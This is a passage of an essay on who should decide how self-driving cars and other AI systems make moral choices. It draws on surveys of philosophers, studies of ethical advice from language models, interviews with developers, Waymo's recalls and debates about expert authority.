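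The public would then use the philosophers' arguments in a process of reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other until they cohere. The philosopher Avner de Shalit has proposed that philosophers talk to the public, for instance by asking people on a bus about immigration, and use what they hear in their own theories. In Mintz-Woo's proposal, philosophers instead work out and publish what each theory implies, and members of the public then compare the theories and their implications in the light of their own values. Two people may understand the arguments equally well and still choose differently. *Call the midwife* (Crisp, Devolder and Pugh, 2025) gives the philosopher a similar role, and its title comes from Socrates' description of himself as a midwife to other people's ideas.

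This account of what ethicists can contribute is modest and convincing, but it doesn't tell people who program cars how to turn individual views into a rule. Mintz-Woo is interested in how individuals form their beliefs, and says that combining those beliefs into a policy is a separate question. A car needs one rule about age, even though well-informed people may reach many different considered views about it.

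His account also depends on philosophers presenting more than their favourite theory. He thinks an ethicist can reasonably argue for her own position if she expects others to argue for rival ones. If she is the only philosopher on a committee, she may do better to act as a "conduit" for the discipline by explaining where the main theories agree and disagree. An ethicist who works alone inside a car company is in that position.

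### What philosophers think of their own expertise

Most philosophers believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training helps people acquire it, according to *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, which reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. About 88 per cent thought philosophers are better than other people at analysing moral problems. This group comprised the 49 per cent of respondents who thought philosophers are also better at judging what is right and the 39 per cent who thought they are better only at analysis. About 11 per cent thought philosophers are better at neither.

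The respondents have a stake in the answer. About a third of them had served at least once as an expert adviser, for example on an ethics committee, and people are invited into such roles because they are believed to have something to offer. Philosophers who specialise in ethics or take part in public advisory work also rated philosophers' moral judgement more highly than others did. Leiter Reports' *An empirical study of philosophers’ views about “moral expertise”* (2021), a blog post about these findings, calls such assessments "rather self-serving".

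The researchers suggest that the answers may still be some evidence. Physicians trust their own ability to diagnose and treat illness, and their long experience gives us a reason to believe them. But a physician who is wrong about a drug will often see the patient get worse, while ethicists rarely get such feedback on their verdicts. The comparison is stronger for analysis, since a colleague can show an ethicist that her conclusion does not follow from her premises. Analysis is also the ability on which nearly all the respondents agreed.

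Besides self-interest, political values could influence these answers. Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, in *Liberal-democratic values and philosophers' beliefs about moral expertise*, extended the same data and found that philosophers were more sceptical about moral expertise in societies with stronger support for liberal-democratic values. They suspect that some philosophers conclude that nobody *is* a better moral judge because they believe that nobody *ought* to have moral authority over fellow citizens. This is a mistake, because a society could recognise that some people judge better and still give everyone an equal vote. The finding is a correlation between countries, so other differences between them might explain it. Still, it suggests that philosophers may underrate their own expertise in some places and overrate it in others.

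### Which ethicist?

A carmaker that asks ethicists for arguments still has to decide whose arguments to consider, and moral theories conflict on the cases where it most wants help. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, may want the car to consider how many years of life each victim would lose. A philosopher who thinks people have equal claims to protection may say the car must not compare victims at all. Both may reason without error, but their agreement on other questions, such as whether to slow down near a school, is more useful to an engineer, because a rule that several theories support does not depend on which of them is correct.

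Ethicists may also overlook the same things because they resemble one another. Savulescu and colleagues warn that relying on philosophers' judgements risks "the tyranny of the unusual few", since professional philosophers are not typical of the population. Hofmann's *Biases in bioethics* (2023) lists concerns other researchers have raised about the ethics of medicine and biology, including "whiteness", "maleness", a Western outlook and a narrow geographical range of topics. Hofmann also suggests that ethicists may overvalue a position because they already hold it, or apply one familiar theory to every problem. His review collects potentially important biases but does not measure how common they are.

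Ethicists' unusual backgrounds do less harm when they check arguments for consistency than when they list considerations, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on who checks it. But a panel of ethicists who all drive to work might carefully analyse how a car should pass a cyclist and never ask how it feels to have a car pull alongside at speed. More training in argument would not fix that, but adding a few people who cycle to work probably would.

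Being paid by an AI company may also bias an ethicist's judgements. There seems to be little direct evidence on this, so the concern rests on what is known about people in general. Hofmann describes a self-serving bias, in which people unwittingly interpret evidence in favour of conclusions that benefit them. An ethicist whose contract is up for renewal may find the company's reasons a little more persuasive than she otherwise would. Some firms sell ethical advice to companies, often working alongside the client's lawyers and public-relations staff, and they can count it as a success if the client wins a lawsuit or survives a scandal.

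A company can get the answer it wants even if every ethicist is honest. Suppose only one ethicist in five approves of a car that takes small risks with cyclists to save its passengers time. If the company talks to ten ethicists chosen at random, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The company can then hire one who approves. She will sincerely defend a view she already held, and nobody outside the company will hear from the other nine.

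Publishing the ethicist's reasons would let critics check her argument without having to trust her. That would not be enough if she reasoned validly from premises that happened to suit her employer. To test her opinion properly, the company could let a cyclists' organisation choose a second ethicist and publish both opinions.

### Whom the public trusts

Few people name philosophers when asked who the moral experts are. In *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, Schmittat and Burgmer asked 47 people recruited online to name groups or professions they considered moral experts. Of the 116 answers, 39 were religious figures or institutions, 24 were police, judges or others connected with the law, and 19 were social workers. Philosophers received eight mentions, as many as medical staff. On average, participants rated the importance of a philosophy degree for a moral expert near the middle of the scale,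 and they rated knowledge of human nature and experience of moral decisions much higher. Only 38 per cent were sure that moral expertise is real.

A group this small can't represent the public, but two larger studies in the same paper also found that people expect a moral expert to be a good person. In one, about 200 people pictured an expert in morality, medicine, science or philosophy. They associated the moral expert with a more virtuous character than any of the others, and with more concern for other people than the philosopher. The professional judges Schmittat and Burgmer questioned did not see these qualities in themselves and did not believe strongly in moral expertise.

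Good character is a poor substitute for the ability to test an argument, because a kind person can still write an inconsistent rule. Character is more relevant to the conflict of interest that can arise when an ethicist is paid for her advice. People who cannot check her reasoning have good reason to ask whether she would tell her employer something unwelcome.

People may have trouble recognising expertise, because they tend to trust experts who agree with them. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) asked 1,776 people about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. Some read that the researcher had a medical degree and long experience of the subject, and others that the researcher had a mechanical engineering degree and much less experience. The descriptions also varied in whether the researcher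 was pro-life, pro-choice or had no stated view.

Credentials increased trust, but agreement with the participant had more than twice as large an effect. Participants gave the engineer who agreed with them an average trust score of 5.05, compared with 4.01 for the medical researcher who disagreed. Pro-life and pro-choice participants were equally prone to favour people who agreed with them. Yet when Güngör and colleagues asked another group what makes someone an expert, its members did not rate political views as especially relevant.

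The researcher in this experiment was not an ethicist, and abortion divides people more bitterly than a car's position in its lane. Still, there is some reason to trust people who agree with you on a moral question. If you are sure that a car must never favour the young, an ethicist who says it should will seem mistaken to you. But people are most likely to stop trusting an ethicist when she shows them that their beliefs conflict, which is also when she is most useful.

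### When people prefer a machine's advice

Several recent experiments have compared advice from language models with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate his advice and advice from GPT-4o, then the latest model behind ChatGPT. *Scientific American* reports that participants rated the model's advice as "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than Appiah's.

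GPT-4o's training data may have included some of Appiah's published answers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that appeared after the release of an older model, GPT-4. They also gave the model a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less. When participants rated single pieces of advice without knowing the source, they found the model's and Appiah's about equally useful. When they compared two answers to the same dilemma, they preferred the model's 57 per cent of the time. A small group of academics and clergy with experience in ethics chose the model's answer 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, too few to show whether such experts prefer the model's advice or Appiah's.

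The ratings do not show that the models had become more reliable than the ethicist, because the raters had no list of correct answers and saw each dilemma in only one wording. They could say how good the advice seemed, but not whether it was right, or whether the adviser would have said something different if the letter had mentioned the same facts in another order.

Ratings of advice can also depend on whether people know who wrote it. In a second study, Meincke and colleagues showed 423 people pairs of answers from the same two sources. Participants preferred the human's advice 46.3 per cent of the time when they did not know who had written it, and 53.2 per cent of the time when they did. Style may matter too. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had earlier found, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's explanations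 of why various acts were right or wrong above explanations by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the model's advantage to its writing style.

Good advice on readers' personal problems is also weak evidence about how an adviser would trade one person's safety for another's. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested language models on the Moral Machine's crashes. In the terms used earlier, most models in the GPT-4o family spared pedestrians over passengers in more than 75 per cent of crashes, compared with about 55 per cent for human visitors. They also slightly favoured saving overweight people over fit ones. Thoughtful advice about a family quarrel would not have revealed either preference. A carmaker choosing an adviser, human or machine, would have to ask directly about passengers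 and pedestrians, more than once and in different words.

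## What do developers know, and how do their interests shape their views?

A carmaker can take advice from ethicists or a language model, but its own engineers and managers decide what the car does. For years, researchers asked the public about crashes but rarely asked developers for their views. In *Bearing the weight*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024) wrote that they knew of no earlier study of what the people who design, deploy and regulate self-driving cars think about the ethics of their work.

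Researchers interviewed 24 experts in Switzerland for about an hour each between March 2022 and February 2023. Nine had worked on self-driving cars, either programming the cars' decisions or working on other parts. Eight were programmers in automation more generally, and the others included professors, company leaders and regulators.

### Doubts about their own morals

The researchers asked participants whether their personal moral views would be a suitable guide for programming how a car behaves in a collision. Eight said no, four were unsure and two said yes. One participant admitted to being "performance driven, aggressive, risk taking", and so perhaps not cautious enough. Another, who programs self-driving cars, said they would refuse to write a rule for such dilemmas without clear guidelines.

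Seventeen of the 24 wanted an ethical framework for these choices. Fourteen thought people from several fields should write it together, and eight mentioned ethicists or philosophers. They were less sure how to enforce the framework. One warned that companies would use a law to attack competitors, but also said that self-regulation tends to be weak. Another thought some programmers would ignore anything short of a law.

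Milford and colleagues conclude that developers need ethical training, partly because only one participant had worked out the basis of their own moral views, while eleven traced theirs to their upbringing. This is a weak reason, because someone can judge well without being able to explain the basis of their judgement, and professional ethicists, who usually can explain it, still give different verdicts when the order of the cases changes. A participant who said "I am just one person" gave a better reason for outside guidance, since even a very wise engineer may not be entitled to decide how a whole country's cars distribute risk.

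### Two crashes and 46 experts

A second paper from the same project, *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025), reports how 46 experts responded when interviewers pressed them about particular crashes. Twenty-four were from Switzerland and 22 from elsewhere, mainly in the West. Thirty-three had direct experience of developing self-driving cars, ten worked more generally on AI, automation or traffic control, and three were regulators. The Swiss participants are probably the same 24 people as in the earlier paper, so this paper is not an independent check on it.

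In the first crash, a car comes round a blind bend, finds two pedestrians in the road and has to hit one of them. The interviewer gave no details about the pedestrians, but asked what the participant would want to know before programming the car's response. In the second, a boulder falls in front of a car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After hearing an answer, the interviewer changed the story, perhaps by adding people, making one of them pregnant or putting one on the wrong side of the road, to see whether the participant would change their mind.

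Thirteen experts kept their view in both cases, and eight changed it in both. Six changed their view only about the two pedestrians, and two only about the boulder. Eleven wavered without settling on a new view, and six avoided answering.

Seventeen participants appealed to the number of lives saved, and ten appealed to traffic rules. One of those ten said that roads are for cars and the pavement is for pedestrians, so the car should stay on the road even if its passengers die. Another expert rejected the idea of jaywalking because it "strips people of their own public space".

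Ten participants referred to responsibility. Eight experts would not let the car swerve into the pedestrian, no matter how many people it was carrying, because the passengers had chosen to travel in it and the pedestrian had not. Only three experts insisted that the car always protect its occupant. Five cared whether a victim was a good person or valuable to society. This is uncomfortably close to the Moral Machine visitors' preference for people of higher status, which mostly disappears when people can choose equal treatment.

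Few of these experts personally favoured the customer, but the numbers don't measure how common each view is among developers. Milford and colleagues chose some participants deliberately and found others through them, and people who know each other may think alike. Even if the 46 had been sampled at random, a count of 17 would be compatible with a true share of about a quarter to a half. The count also can't be compared with the results of public surveys, because their participants picked an answer from a list, while the experts had to come up with their own reasons.

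The interviews don't test reliability any better. Each participant faced different challenges, so someone who kept their view may have faced easier ones. Nearly everyone also considered the two pedestrians before the boulder, which may have influenced what they said about the boulder.

### What developers notice that the dilemma leaves out

Some of the experts' most useful answers questioned the scenario itself. One developer would steer away from the closer pedestrian to give the car more time to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car travelling at 60 km/h detects one pedestrian 12 metres ahead on the left and another 18 metres ahead on the right. If it brakes at once, its speed after *d* metres is √(*v*² − 2*ad*), where *v* is its initial speed and *a* is how quickly it slows down. Braking hard on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, it would hit the nearer pedestrian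 at 38 km/h or the farther one at 18 km/h. This calculation leaves out the tyre grip that steering would use up. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive the slower impact, so the developer has good reason to reject the premise that one of the two must die.

By the same calculation, if the car had been travelling at 40 km/h before braking, it would have stopped in less than nine metres and hit nobody. Whoever let it take a blind bend at 60 km/h had therefore already made a moral choice.

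Developers also know that cars have to predict what people will do. One expert argued that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so it is safer for the car to give the group more space. Another pointed out that a car driving into a crowd would not hit everyone in the same way. The Moral Machine's crash scenarios did not include either factor. An engineer could study both with crash records and simulations to find out how many people each manoeuvre endangers.

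Another participant noted that a car's sensors may not even give a reliable count of the people present. Suppose they detect one pedestrian on the right and two figures on the left, but there is a 50 per cent chance that one of the figures on the left is a poster. The expected number of people on the left is 1.5. Anyone writing a rule to save more lives must therefore decide whether the car should act on that average or only when the numbers are fairly certain. Members of the public who say in surveys that they want to save more lives have not answered this question, and have probably not been asked it.

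One participant's appeal to traffic rules also had a technical basis. A programmer can tell a car to always stay between the white lines. If the car may cross them in special cases, somebody has to list those cases, and the participant thought the programmer would soon "run out of lists". This is a real drawback of a complicated rule, but not a decisive one, because a car that never leaves its lane will sometimes hit a person it could safely have driven around.

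### Money, blame and engineering habits

An expert can know a great deal about cars and still consider how a car's choice would look for the manufacturer. When an interviewer asked what a car should do if it had to choose between a school bus full of children and one other person, one participant thought saving the children sounded much better, especially from "a company PR perspective". The participant then said that killing one person didn't sound good either: "This is not good either way for the company."

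Concern for reputation will often lead a company to the popular answer, and most people would also save the bus. But reputation depends on what people notice. A crash with a school bus makes the news, but a slightly higher risk to cyclists across a whole fleet may not. A company that relies on its public-relations staff to judge what matters could therefore handle the dramatic cases well and neglect everyday risks.

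Companies also have a financial interest in selling cars. One participant had heard from several companies that their highest priority is the survival of the people in the vehicle. This is second-hand evidence from one person, but it suggests why interviews with individual developers may not predict how cars behave. An engineer who thinks the pedestrian should live may work on a car designed to save the passenger, because that is what managers and customers want.

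Fear of liability makes people look for the choice that will be easiest to defend afterwards, which may not be the most profitable one. In the Swiss interviews, one participant asked, "What will happen to me if something like that happens?" Another was troubled that a driver who kills someone can face criminal charges in Europe, but that there may be nobody criminally responsible when a program does it.

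Traffic rules appeal to anyone who fears a lawsuit. If a pedestrian was jaywalking and the car stayed in its lane, the manufacturer can say that the pedestrian was at fault. But citing the rules does not prove that a developer is protecting himself. Many of the ordinary Americans in Bigman and Gray's research, who had no lawsuit to fear, also wanted the car to spare people who were obeying the law.

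The request for an outside framework is just as hard to interpret, because it may come from modesty or from a wish to let someone else take the blame. One Swiss expert thought programmers would be happy to follow a guideline because they don't want to be responsible for a death. Still, twelve of the 24 accepted that they would bear some moral responsibility, and only five denied having any. Some of those five did not work on the software that steers the car.

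Developers' responsibility is also of little use if they lack the power to act on it. One participant observed that a young programmer who sees something wrong may keep quiet for fear of losing the job. A company whose engineers have sound moral views can still make a bad car if they can't safely object.

Engineers may also turn a moral question into a technical one without any selfish motive, because they are good at technical questions. When asked about the boulder, one expert replied that the car might brake in time. Milford and colleagues count this among the six evasive responses. They also include the answer of a participant who wanted the car to distribute risk according to several principles. This seems harsh, because distributing risk that way is a moral position, and it fits real driving better than the dilemma does. But it is incomplete until somebody says how much each person's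 risk should count.

An interviewer can check whether an expert's technical reason is the real one by asking the expert to imagine that engineers have solved the problem. For example, an expert who would steer a car away from a group because groups are unpredictable could be asked about a car that predicts everyone's movements perfectly. If the expert would still protect the group, the number of lives must matter too. Without such a check, a company could treat the balance between a passenger's safety and a cyclist's as a technical matter and see no reason to consult anyone outside the engineering department.

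### Do people who work on AI share the public's priorities?

Larger studies have compared developers with the public on AI in general. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 140 AI practitioners, 516 members of the public in a sample that matched the US population, and 607 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data for AI companies. These counts exclude participants whom the researchers removed for inattention.

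Participants first picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12. They then rated values such as safety, privacy and fairness for systems that predicted disease, screened loan applications, matched adverts to viewers or recommended films. Finally, they said which of two conflicting values developers should put first.

In the public sample, 76 per cent chose safety as one of their five values, and more than 60 per cent chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often and were more likely than the public to choose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity.

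Practitioners also rated most values, including fairness, as less important than the public did. This is consistent with their first answers, because someone can rank fairness higher while caring slightly less about every value. The differences in ratings were small. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, practitioners rated privacy, safety, accountability, fairness and transparency 0.06 to 0.10 lower than the public, whose ratings were typically about 0.8.

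When values conflicted, the groups mostly agreed. All of them put safety ahead of both transparency and people's autonomy, and privacy ahead of performance. The public split almost equally between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness.

Commercial interest doesn't explain these results well, because it would presumably lead developers to stress performance, and practitioners stressed it less than the public did. Technical knowledge doesn't explain them well either, since familiarity with machine learning did not predict different priorities. Political leaning accounts for about 27 per cent of the gap over fairness, as 52 per cent of practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26 per cent of the public. Women and Black participants gave most values higher ratings, and their smaller numbers among the practitioners account for about 15 per cent of that group's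 lower ratings.

Most of the gap therefore remains unexplained, and some of it may come from how Jakesch and colleagues recruited their practitioners. Of the original 175 practitioners, 156 answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company. Choosing fairness in a survey also requires no sacrifice, so the answers cannot show whether the same people would delay a product to make it fairer.

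The crowdworkers' priorities were much closer to the public's, so a company could learn something from surveying crowdworkers as a quick check on its staff's assumptions. However, Jakesch and colleagues warn that opinion research can't replace ethical reasoning.

In a much larger survey for the Pew Research Center, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions about AI's effects in 2024. They found the experts among the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, so the group includes academics as well as developers.

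| View | AI experts | US public | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| I am more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | 36 |
| I am very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% | 31 |
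| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | 25 |
| I am very concerned about people having less connection with each other | 37% | 57% | 20 |
| I have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | 4 |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% | 2 |
| I am very concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |

Experts and the public differ most about what AI will do and whether they will gain from it. They hardly differ about wanting more control, and in both groups more people worried that regulation would be too weak than that it would go too far. Much of the disagreement is therefore about forecasts, where experts may know more. Experts are not always more optimistic than the public, since 62 per cent of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public. But experts who expect to benefit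 from AI may be right about themselves and still be poor judges of how it will affect other workers, such as cashiers.

The experts' views also differed by employer. Sixty per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at companies. Both groups had similar confidence in the government, so company employees were not just more trusting in general. Self-interest may explain the gap, but employees may also see safeguards that outsiders don't, and people who distrust companies may prefer to work at universities. The results represent only the experts who responded, and opinions may have changed since 2024.

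### How Waymo's cars became more assertive

Developers' actions are better evidence of their priorities than their survey answers, and Waymo is a good example. The company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars had a reputation for extreme caution, but by June 2025 some were starting to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, according to SFist (2025), a local news site that summarised reporting by the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Human drivers often do this, although it is technically against the rules.

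Waymo's engineers had been testing such behaviour, partly so that passengers would arrive sooner. David Margines, a director of product management, argued that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what people expect of a driver. In December, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quoted another product director, Chris Ludwick, who said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" and called this "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco".

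Jennifer Jeffries told Bindley that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown because the cars were not agile enough, but now she is happy to. Marc Schreiber was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it in a crosswalk, and he preferred the cars when they strictly followed the law. The change helped a passenger but unsettled a pedestrian, and neither article describes Waymo asking pedestrians about it beforehand.

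Ludwick's explanation combines technical knowledge with commercial interest. A car that always gives way can hold up everybody behind it, and Waymo's staff have seen this happen. To grow, the company also needs its cars to cope with busy streets. Both are reasons for the same change, so nobody can tell from the outcome which mattered more.

Waymo reported that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers did. That is a strong argument for having the cars on the road, but the figure covers everything they do, so it can't show whether starting earlier at crosswalks makes pedestrians safer. Waymo's engineers could measure how many seconds the early start saves and how often a pedestrian turns back. Pedestrians could then judge whether the time saved is worth the risk. Waymo chose this driving style for all its passengers and everyone they pass,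 whereas owners of private cars might one day choose a brisk style for themselves.

Waymo could not rely on traffic law alone because, as Ludwick pointed out, the rules can conflict. A car should not cross a double yellow line, but it should not block traffic either. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get past a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. An engineer who says that a car should just obey the rules still has to decide which rule it should break when two conflict.

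The law can also permit more speed than is wise. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, reports that a Waymo car with no passengers struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but about 40 feet earlier it had been 15 mph. The law leaves developers to decide whether a car should speed up as soon as it is allowed to when children are nearby. The facts reported do not establish that a more cautious program would have prevented the collision.

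### School buses and freeways

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether Waymo's cars were doing so. Waymo updated its software in November and announced a recall in December, which meant changing the software.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus, and set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. The developers may have regarded this feature as courtesy to other traffic, but it could put a bus's progress ahead of a child's safety, an order of priority that presumably nobody at Waymo endorsed.

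The safety engineer Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, thinks this explanation is incomplete, because many videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. He also reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road in the meantime while school buses were operating. Waymo declined, and the district's police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment". On 12 January 2026 another Waymo passed an Austin bus that was picking up children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

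Waymo had a serious argument against pausing for several hours a day. It said that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, so replacing them with human drivers might have injured more people. But a good average record did not make the cars safe around school buses, and Waymo would have lost business by pausing. Koopman objects that Waymo was gambling with children's lives and that "it is not their gamble to make".

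Koopman compares the 24 violations by Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars in Austin with more than 7,000 by all drivers in a much larger population, and estimates that the problem affects about 1 per cent of human-driven cars. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a taxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car and meets more buses. It is more telling that, according to the school district, about 98 per cent of people who received one ticket that term did not receive a second. "The Waymos were not learning," a district official told The Texas Tribune (2026). A fine can teach one driver to stop, but Waymo's cars share software, so they will all keep making the same mistake until the company corrects it.

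It is hard to say who decided on the recall. It was formally voluntary, and Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, presented it as the company's own decision in a statement quoted in Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. But the regulator was already investigating, and Koopman says Waymo acted only when public pressure began.

A regulator acted first in November 2026, when California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then suspended its service on interstate highways nationwide, which went further than California could require. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo also recalled the software in all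 4,488 of its vehicles, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them.

In these cases, Waymo made its cars more assertive on its own initiative, and restricted or corrected them after outsiders complained or intervened. The cases don't show that developers protect other road users only under pressure, because journalists and regulators pay attention when something goes wrong. If Waymo's engineers had quietly taught the cars to give cyclists another half a metre, it would probably not have made the news.

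## Who has a right to be asked, however well they judge?

Koopman's complaint about Waymo's taxis and Austin's school buses is that the company had no right to take the gamble. That complaint would stand even if Waymo had calculated the risk perfectly. Its engineers surely know more about their cars than Austin's parents do, but that doesn't give them the right to decide how much risk those parents' children should bear.

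### Knowing best and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund argues that being right does not give anyone authority over other people, and he calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) gives the example of a doctor who may know exactly which operation a patient needs. Her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from her knowledge. Most people have never consented to their government, so someone who wants to rule them because he knows best needs some other justification.

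Suppose one religion is true. If those who know best should rule, its followers may govern everyone else, including people who honestly doubt it. To avoid this result, Estlund proposes that a justification for coercing people must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. He leaves the boundary open but disqualifies crazy and vicious views, so a racist's objection to equality carries no weight. A mistaken view can still qualify. A cyclist who reasonably rejects utilitarianism could therefore ask why a utilitarian's theory should govern how closely cars pass him, even if the theory is correct.

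John Stuart Mill made a more moderate proposal, that everyone should vote but the better educated should get extra votes. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund grants that education helps people govern wisely, but objects that educated people may also share some bias that cancels the benefit. A government could correct for race, class and gender by choosing a balanced sample of the educated, but people could still reasonably suspect a bias that nobody has thought to measure. They could suspect the same of a panel of ethicists with the final say over how a self-driving car behaves.

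Estlund applies this objection to disadvantaged groups too. Victims of injustice may understand injustice better than others, but their experience may also have distorted their judgement in other ways. So cyclists who demand extra votes have to base their claim on the risk they bear, not on having better judgement about the road.

The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed, replying in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's test would also rule out democracy, since reasonable people can object to any political arrangement.

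Estlund answers that democracy should work like a jury trial. A guilty verdict binds the jailer even if the jury was wrong, because trials tend to reach the truth by a method that people can accept. Tossing a coin would be just as fair to both sides, but nobody would have much reason to respect the result. This may not satisfy Mulligan, because some reasonable people might reject voting as well. But his objection to Estlund's test for legitimate authority does not show that knowledge alone confers authority, which is the claim an engineer or an ethicist would need.

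### The case for leaving it to the competent

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that forcing people to obey incompetent voters is like forcing them to have an operation by an incompetent surgeon. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts the defendant. Brennan thinks the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict, even if he is guilty. He concludes that when a decision has high stakes and people cannot escape it, competent people must make it competently. He thinks most democracies should therefore restrict the vote, perhaps with an exam.

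Brennan avoids the expert/boss fallacy because he says only that incompetent people should not be in charge, not that experts should be. His principle fits self-driving cars well, because a pedestrian cannot opt out of a car's decision rule, which may kill her. If engineers took that rule directly from the Moral Machine's game, she could complain much as Brennan's defendant does.

It is less clear whom the principle would exclude. Brennan accepts that reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the line between competence and incompetence, so an exam would wrong some of them, but he thinks letting everyone vote is worse. For cars, a test of moral judgement might not favour ethicists, since the order in which they see the cases sways them too. A test of technical knowledge would favour engineers, and some of them work for companies that profit from the result.

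Juries also suggest a remedy that excludes fewer people. American courts draw jurors at random from the adult population, dismiss some for bias, and present evidence to the rest. A few dozen people, unlike a whole electorate, could realistically be taught about braking distances. Brennan's principle therefore supports briefing a cross-section of the public at least as strongly as leaving the public out.

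Even people who want to defer to experts may disagree about which ones. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens of a diverse society may have good reason to follow different experts, so no single expert has authority over all of them. A Catholic and a utilitarian, for example, would probably choose different ethicists, but the self-driving cars on their street will follow the same rules around both of them.

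Consulting people may also change which options are available. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that experts might make the best choice from a poor set of options, while less expert people make an imperfect choice from a better set. For example, residents who had helped write the rules for driverless taxis might agree to give the cars their own stopping places, so that they no longer had to pull across a cycle lane. Residents might never agree to this if the rules came from a panel of experts that nobody trusted.

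### Makers, users, everyone, or another machine

There are four obvious candidates to decide what a machine should do. Its makers can act quickly and know what is technically possible, but they have a product to sell, and nobody has given them authority over strangers the machine might affect, such as a cyclist.

Users could choose their own settings calmly, long before any emergency, but they would still be choosing for people outside the car as well as for themselves.

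The public could decide together, through a legislature, a panel or a survey. This gives more of the people at risk a voice, but it is slow, and somebody must first decide whom to ask and what to do if opinion is evenly divided. A majority may also use its votes to push risk onto everyone else.

Finally, people could leave the decision to another machine built for the purpose. This mostly postpones the problem, because the makers still decide if they choose what the machine learns from, and the owners decide if it learns from their behaviour. Language models have also shown odd preferences in the Moral Machine's crash scenarios, which is another reason for caution.

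Who should decide may depend on the machine. If a reading lamp learns when to dim, its owner can decide, because hardly anyone else will notice. A car on a public street affects too many people for its owner alone to decide.

### Whom does the car act for?

Users have the best claim to be asked when their own lives are at stake. The Conversation calls the tunnel dilemma an end-of-life decision for the driver, like a patient's choice about treatment. The child's life is at stake too, so the comparison works better when nobody else is in danger. Suppose a car carrying one adult meets a deer on an empty road. She may or may not want the car to risk swerving to save the deer, and it is hard to see why an engineer should overrule her.

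The philosopher Johanna Thoma adds that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. Whose choice it is depends on what Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car makes decisions on behalf of people, but it is often unclear which people. It might act for the individual who would otherwise have faced the choice, such as its owner, or for someone who controls many cars at once, such as a designer or a regulator.

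This matters mainly if people would give the car different instructions. Thoma argues that they may, because a person making one risky choice can reasonably want something different from a person setting a policy for thousands.

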